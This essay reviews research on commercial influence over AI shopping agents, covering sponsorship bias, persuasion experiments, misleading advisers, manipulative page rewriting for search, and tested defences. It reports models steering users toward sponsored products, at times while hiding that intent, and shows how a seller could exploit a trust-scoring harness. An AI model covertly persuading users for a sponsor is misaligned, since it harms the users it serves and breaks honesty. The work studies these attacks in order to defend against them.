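An operator can influence a model without mentioning a product by telling it whose agent it is. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) varied whom a shopping agent worked for and found, according to its subtitle, that "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". This bias would be hard to spot in a system prompt, because a line such as "you are a sales assistant for this shop" looks harmless.

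Wu and colleagues tested more explicit instructions, telling models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Many models moved in the intended direction, but often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight in all but one case, often recommending it more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended thinking, became much less likely to recommend it whatever the instruction. An operator's promise that it has told its agent to put customers first is therefore weak evidence that the agent does so.

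### Selling a trip

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) tried to measure how much a commission changes what travellers accept. One language model plays a travel agency. It is told that the agency earns a commission, and it writes a sales message about a package of flights and a hotel. Another model plays the traveller, reads the message and rates the package's perceived fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed rule turns these ratings into a decision to accept or reject. The same simulated traveller then considers the same package after reading a plain list of its specifications.

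With Qwen-14B as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, a net change of 11 decisions in 143. With Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 3.50 points, or five decisions, which could be due to chance. A larger test with 270 pairs gave a statistically significant increase of 2.96 points.

Liu attributes the difference in acceptance to the commission, but one text is a sales pitch and the other a bare list. An enthusiastic message from an agency with no commission might have raised acceptance just as much. A better comparison would be with a message from a model told to find the traveller the best trip. In the 143 cases, the traveller was also close to the threshold, so a small push could change the decision. The effect would be smaller among ordinary travellers, and nobody has checked that the simulated travellers behave like real ones.

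### Sponsored books and real readers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a Kindle book to receive afterwards. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored", so a participant who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

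Participants later named any products they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those products that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
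| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The model's words made far more difference than the position of the books. The warning and labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. This fits the earlier experiments on disclosure, in which people who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest still corrected too little for it. Hiding the intent made persuasion harder to detect but less effective, so an operator that hides it gives up some sales.

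Most people did not notice the persuasion. Only 22.3% of those in the third group reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the books the model had promoted.

The study measured welfare by whether participants kept their book instead of taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by the choices they had been persuaded to make.

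That is reassuring only about these books. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. Participants also paid nothing for them. Losing an hour to a slightly less suitable novel is much less harmful than overpaying for a flight by $750. If the sellers that pay the highest commissions also charge the highest prices, equally effective persuasion would cost users a lot of money.

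### The case for advertising

Salvi and colleagues recall that AI companies once called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". But models are expensive to run, and most people don't want to pay for them. According to Maier and colleagues, Google brought ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

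*Monetizing Intelligence* also argues that advertising can make it profitable to serve people well who would get no useful service if subscriptions were the only source of income. Limiting ads reduces commercial interference, but also the money available for better answers. Suppose it costs an operator $2 a month to serve someone who won't pay, and ads bring in $3. Without ads, the operator would lose $2 a month by serving her, so she would have no assistant.

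The strength of this argument depends on where the ad appears. ChatGPT shows its ads separately, below the answer. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that this separation matters more than the label, since position alone had little effect and persuasion had a large effect even with labels. A user can ignore an ad below an answer, but an answer that costs her $750 on one flight costs more than three years of a $20 monthly subscription. Separating the ads also doesn't determine how the assistant chooses what goes into the answer.

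Operators have a reason to treat users well, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because people may leave an assistant that gives bad advice. That reason is weaker for flights than for groceries, since people buy flights less often and may never learn that there was a cheaper fare. Honesty can also reduce users' trust in the assistant. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing that a product was an advertisement made people trust the AI less, even though they had asked for that product.

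*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that general assistants stay neutral between brands and that merchants sell through separate agents that openly represent them. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* likewise argues that agents should either work for their users or make clear that they work for a company. Under either arrangement, a user could treat a merchant's agent like any other seller.

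### What an outsider can check

A user can ask for a comparison table, look up the recommended product elsewhere, and ask the agent whether anyone pays for its recommendations. Only a "yes" is very informative, because models often failed to mention a sponsorship. An ordinary ad blocker won't help much. Pouryousef and colleagues checked the links of known ads in agents' tools against EasyList, a widely used blocklist, and only 4.5% matched.

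An auditor can send the same request many times, changing only one detail, such as the user's occupation, to see whether poorer and richer users get different advice. An auditor can also check whether recommendations change when published commission rates do. If a shop doubles its commission on headphones but not on speakers, and an agent then recommends that shop more often for headphones only, the commission is the likely reason. These tests need a lot of data. For example, reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 58% in how often the agent recommends the shop takes about 600 requests before the commission change and 600 after it.

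Small technical choices can also ruin an audit. Maier and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies, but at first set its token limit too low for it to finish reasoning. Sponsored recommendations then appeared to make up 4.7% of the total, while the original results implied about 65%.

To detect slanted questions, an auditor needs the whole conversation and a list of the products the agent could have offered, because the final answer alone isn't enough. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a language model judged 20 conversations with slanted questions. It found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, although five were clearly worse for her than the alternative. When it checked whether the questions had covered the main tradeoff, it marked all 20 conversations as failing.

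The clearest test of a sponsorship's effect is to run the same agent with and without it. Only the operator, or a regulator with the power to demand the test, can do this, because outsiders can't see or change the system prompt.

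## Remedies that have been tested

Some remedies change how an agent reasons about a recommendation, and others change what it reads. For example, a search engine can demote suspicious pages, and a platform can keep sales language out of its listings. All of these remedies risk penalising honest sellers, whose pages often look much like manipulative ones.

### Advice from someone who knows the answer

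*Under the Influence* tests the agent's own reasoning most directly. The researchers gave six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, three tasks: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, picking the one code change out of four that fixed a security flaw, and picking the best deal from four classified ads. In some runs, each model worked alone. In others, GPT-5 acted as an adviser and sent a message before every decision. It had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. The agents were told only that the suggestion came from an external adviser.

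The shopping task covered ten items, from cars to phones. For each one, the agent saw the title, price and description of four real ads from Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji, including a scam that the site later removed. In an example with classic cars, one convertible cost $40,000, about half the price of two of the others. The honest adviser warned that this was suspiciously far below the market price, while the dishonest one presented it as a saving of more than $40,000.

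| Success rate | Alone | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe download | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Code change | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Shopping | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Misleading advice cut success by 40.6 percentage points on average. With it, the models did slightly worse on the shopping task than random picks, which would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 67% to 10%. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the download task but only from 70% to 60% on the code task. The download task had just four versions, so its figures for single models are rough.

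An agent that doesn't know its adviser's motives may still be right to listen. In the shopping task, these models would have done better with an adviser than without one if at least 66% of advisers had been honest. But when the researchers asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, the average in the shopping task was +0.65 for helpful advice and −0.48 for misleading advice. The researchers conclude that the models could judge the advice but trusted the adviser too readily to do so unless asked.

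### Keeping the sales pitch away from the choice

The researchers then built a "vigilance harness". A harness is software that controls what a model reads and what happens to its answers. This one asks the model three questions in separate conversations, so that the adviser's wording can affect only the first answer:

1. Which action does the adviser recommend?
2. How good would that action be, from −1 to 1? (The model doesn't see the adviser's message.)
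3. Which action would the model choose if it had no adviser?

The harness combines the answers using a running estimate of how far to trust the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5. (The rational model of vigilance used the same letter for a speaker's benevolence.) If the answer to the second question is *v*, the harness takes (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of such advice from a helpful adviser and (1 − v)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives a provisional level of trust, *B*:

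B = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The harness moves its trust only part of the way toward *B*:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (B − λ)

The step size α (alpha) is 0.5 in the experiments, and |v| is the size of *v* without its sign, so a lukewarm valuation barely changes the trust. Finally, the harness scores each possible action *a*:

score(a) = τ × [1 if the model chose *a*] + λ × [1 if the adviser recommended *a*]

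Here τ (tau) is the weight on the model's own ability, which the researchers set to an estimate of the model's success rate without the adviser. If the model and the adviser disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ.

Suppose an adviser recommends a pair of headphones that the model values at −0.6. The two likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.8, so *B* is 0.2. Trust changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5), or −0.09, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.41. With an own-ability weight of 0.7, the harness ignores the advice.

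Suppose the adviser is honest, and the model scores each of its recommendations at +0.6. Trust rises to 0.59 after the first message, 0.67 after the second and 0.73 after the third. Because trust passes 0.7 only after the third message, the harness discards the first two good recommendations wherever they differ from the model's own choice.

### Why one purchase is too few

After one favourable message with score v, trust is 0.5 + v²/4, so it can't exceed 0.75 even if the model gives the advice the top score of 1. With an own-ability weight of 0.7, a single recommendation has to score at least 0.9 to change the choice. The harness therefore has almost no chance to learn that a seller is honest during a shopping trip with one decision.

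In the shopping task, helpful advice had an average value of 0.65, which would raise trust to about 0.60. The models succeeded alone 68% of the time, so their own choices usually prevailed.

The researchers compared the harness with a warning prompt, which told the agent that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow it only if it believed it was correct. These are the results for shopping:

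| Remedy | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning prompt | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Harness, weight set to own ability | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| Harness, weight fixed at 0.5 | 58.3% | 93.3% |

Across all three tasks, the harness raised success by 36.4 points and the warning raised it by 18.1 when the advice was misleading. When the advice was helpful, the harness lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6.

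The harness protected the models mainly by getting them to ignore the adviser. With it, they succeeded 67% of the time with misleading advice and 74% with helpful advice, close to the 71% they achieved alone. If half of all advisers were malicious, the harness would do no better than ignoring every message. Compared with no remedy, it raises overall success only if more than about a third of the advice is malicious. The share may be that high among messages from strangers on a classified-ads site, but that seems too pessimistic for ordinary product pages. A user might still want the protection when less of the advice is malicious, because losing $40,000 to a scam is worse than buying the second-best car.

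The weight of 0.5, in the last row of the table, looks better for a single purchase. With it, the harness follows any first recommendation that the model values above zero. Compared with working alone, the shoppers kept the whole benefit of good advice and lost less than 10 points to bad advice. The researchers emphasise the weight based on the model's own ability, which gave the highest success rate averaged over all three tasks and both kinds of advice. On the download task, helpful advice led to success only 33% of the time with the lower weight of 0.5, because the models valued even the right links at close to zero. These comparisons are rough because they are based on only ten sets of ads and four sets of websites.

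A seller could also exploit the way the harness accumulates trust. The score depends on past recommendations, and the value of the current one affects it only through one small update. If an adviser makes five recommendations that the model values at +0.6, the trust score reaches 0.83. A sixth valued at −0.6 lowers it only to 0.75, still above 0.7, so the harness would follow the advice even though the model gave it a negative value. Dishonest eBay sellers do the same when they build up a good record before cheating. Rejecting any recommendation with a negative value, whatever the adviser's record, might fix this.

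The trust also rises based only on the model's own valuations, with no check on how a purchase turned out, so if the valuations are wrong, the harness will be wrong too. In a supplementary test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the warning prompt beat the harness.

This is harder to apply to product pages. In the experiment, the adviser's message and the ads were separate texts, so the model could value a car without reading the pitch. On a headphone maker's page, "40 hours" is both the pitch and the only evidence of battery life. If the harness hid that figure, it would need to provide evidence from another source.

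### Demoting pages written for AI systems

A search provider can stop manipulative pages before they reach the model. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence against malicious GEO. Its benchmark gives a model ten relevant web pages for each question, one of them rewritten using one of seven GEO methods. The rewrite adds features such as statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing but stays consistent with the original's facts, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. Without the defence, the rewritten page served as a source for 50.3% of answers, averaged over five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The defence reduced this to 6.2%.

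The defence has two stages. The first retrains a reranker, a small model that scores pages for relevance and passes the best ones to the model that writes the answer. The reranker learned from 36 examples to rank both an original page and another relevant page above a rewritten version of the original. Including the other page makes the reranker less likely to learn only the peculiarities of the matched pairs of originals and rewrites.

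To keep the training from disrupting the order of honest pages, Li and colleagues measured how much it changed each page's ranking probability:

r = log(new probability / old probability)

They then penalised the squared difference in *r* between two honest pages. If both go from 10% to 12%, the penalty is zero. If one goes to 12% and the other stays at 10%, the penalty is (log 1.2)², or 0.033.

The second stage adds written notes to the model's prompt. To write them, another model compared successful answers, which avoided the rewritten page and used good sources, with answers that failed to do one or the other. The notes give general advice on warning signs, on innocent pages that show the same signs, and on cases where caution would leave an answer without enough support. Notes written for one model also worked on the others, and the rewritten page appeared in 4–9% of their answers.

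Li and colleagues also measured the cost to honest pages, as the use of unaltered pages relative to an answer based on ten unaltered ones. The results for GPT-5.5 separate the two stages:

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Retrained reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Notes only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
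| Both stages | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The warning made GPT-5.5 use fewer sources of every kind, much as the warning prompt made shoppers ignore good advice. The reranker accounted for most of the reduction in attacks and did not have this side effect. Adding the notes halved the remaining attacks but also reduced the use of honest pages by 12 points, so a provider might reasonably leave them out.

Averaged over the five models, the models kept 94.1% of their honest-page use with the full defence, compared with 87.8% with no defence and 83.3% with the warning. Two models raised the 94.1% average by using more honest pages than in the reference answers. The other three kept about 87% with or without the defence. On this measure, the defence reduces the use of honest pages little, if at all.

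The measure doesn't cover honest pages that have been rewritten for clarity. A headphone maker might hire a GEO writer to present accurate test results more clearly, and the reranker has been trained to demote that sort of rewrite. The attack figure also doesn't account for how often answers would have used the original page. If the original would have appeared in 35% of answers, a neutral defence would bring the rewritten page back to 35%. Pushing it down to 6% penalises the maker for the writing style, even though the facts are the same.

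That penalty might be acceptable if it ended the arms race in which every seller pays for GEO and none gains, but sellers will adapt. The defence worked against four rewriting methods that weren't used in its training, but nobody had designed those methods to beat it.

### Listings without the sales talk

Platforms that control their listings can remove sales language before an agent reads it. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) studied registries, directories where providers describe tools that agents can use, such as an email sender. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools. Adding four kinds of empty praise to a tool's description, including "world-class" and a claim of popularity, raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a checkable specification instead, such as the resolution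 of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

The praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the task. In one task, the user needed to email 120 people, and one tool could reach only 3 recipients while the other could reach 500. Across four tasks with numerical limits, nano chose the inadequate tool 51% of the time with praise, up from 16% without it. Mini, tested on two of these tasks, went from 0% to 21%. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Mistakes were most common when comparing the tools required more than reading one number, as with a 300 MB file and limits of 5 MB and 2 GB.

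Wang then put the limits into structured fields. The table shows how often nano chose the tool that could do the job when the other one's limit was too low:

| Format | Praise on the inadequate tool | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
| Structured fields | 75% | 88% |

Removing praise from the prose helped more than adding fields beside it. The fields made little difference once the praise was gone, so they helped mainly by weakening its effect. For mini, adding the fields alone did nothing, but removing the sales text brought it to 100%.

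Other fixes depended more on the model. In an earlier exploratory experiment, a "Sponsored" label reduced the heavily promoted tool's share of choices by 26–34 points in four of five models, but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed the share only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. A registry that serves many agents can't rely on all of them to heed a warning, so Wang recommends that registries show limits as fields, hide providers' sales text from agents until they have chosen, and randomise the order of listings. Order matters because the first of two identical tools had a share of choices 72 points higher than the second.

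These changes would help honest providers who describe their tools plainly. For nano, praise multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 23. If two providers competed and only one used praise, the other would get about 1 in 24 choices, or 4%, instead of half. Once agents no longer see the praise, neither provider has a reason to write it for them.

But an honest provider may have something useful to say that doesn't fit in a field. If a headphone shop had fields only for price, weight and battery life, its agent customers wouldn't learn that a pair is comfortable with glasses. Wang's experiments can't measure this loss, because the praise in the main experiments was deliberately uninformative. Registries would also have to verify entries to catch false figures, and Wang didn't test verification.

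The three changes have also not been tested together. The main experiments used two small models and lists of two tools, and Wang chose several of the analyses, including the one in the table, after seeing the data. The effect of combined praise is better supported, because it appeared again, at 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, in tasks Wang had set aside until the analysis was final.

### What developers tell their models

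*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, says that Claude should use judgement about search results, documents and tool outputs. Claude can reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. It should treat any instructions in such content as information, not as commands.

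OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly gives tool outputs no authority by default, so a model doesn't have to follow instructions it finds on a web page. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of whose instructions take priority essentially unchanged, although the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties.

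KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on context, which includes tool results, files and memories of earlier conversations. Under this section, a model shouldn't use information just because it's available. It should weigh the likely benefit against the risk that the information is out of date or that the model has misread it. When something is unclear or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays invoices checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

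A shopping agent could accept a shop's claim about a cable's length but check with the user before sending $300 to an unfamiliar site.

Both companies' guidance is clearer about how to treat instructions than about how to treat claims from parties with a financial interest. Scepticism toward low-quality websites won't help much with a headphone maker's site, which may be polished and mostly accurate even though the maker profits from the sale. A model that followed the guidance would still have to work out how far to trust the maker's battery figure. That may be unavoidable in a general document, because the right level of trust varies by claim and by seller.

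The guidance also does not show how the models behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The weak results for warning prompts are a reason to be cautious about general advice, but they may not apply to these guidance documents, because developers also use them in training.

### What each remedy needs

The remedies depend on different information, and a shopping agent on its own can get only some of it.

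| Remedy | What it needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for a seller's interest | Who gains from the sale, and how much more from one product than another | The agent, if the page discloses it |
| Warning or reminder prompt | Only a general suspicion | Anyone who writes the agent's prompt |
| Vigilance harness | Evidence that the adviser didn't write, and ideally several encounters | An agent with other sources and a memory |
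| Retrained reranker | Examples of pages before and after GEO rewriting | The search provider |
| Structured fields | Control of the listings and a way to verify entries | The shop or registry |
| Detecting coordinated accounts | Posting times, titles and clients across many accounts | The platform, and outsiders in part |

An agent can most easily account for a source's financial interest when that interest is visible. It can tell that a manufacturer wrote its own page, and it can often see an affiliate code in a link. The one-sentence reminder that made models' product ratings follow their trust in YouTubers worked under these conditions, since every message came from a sponsored channel. It would help less with an unlabelled article on a news site, where the agent doesn't know that someone paid for the coverage.

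Independent evidence works even when a source's financial interest is hidden. If a tester measured 24 hours, the agent can correct a claim of 35 hours without finding out who paid for it. Such evidence is scarcest for new and obscure products. Models can also mistake a copied table for a second independent source. Retraining can reduce that error in a small model, but only the developer or someone else with access to the model's weights can do it.

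A track record takes longest to build, and one user may buy headphones only every few years, so her agent will never see enough purchases from one maker to learn how much it exaggerates. An operator with a million users could pool their results. If 500 buyers of a brand's headphones reported measured battery life, the operator could estimate quite precisely how much the brand exaggerates on average, and give the result to every user's agent. The operator would need permission to collect the data and, like any reputation system, would have trouble with buyers who don't report and sellers who change their names.

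Platforms can see information that no page shows, such as which accounts post the same article within minutes of each other. But they may have little reason to act on it if they earn money from the sellers involved. Baidu's assistant cited promotional articles on Baijiahao even though Baidu owns that platform.
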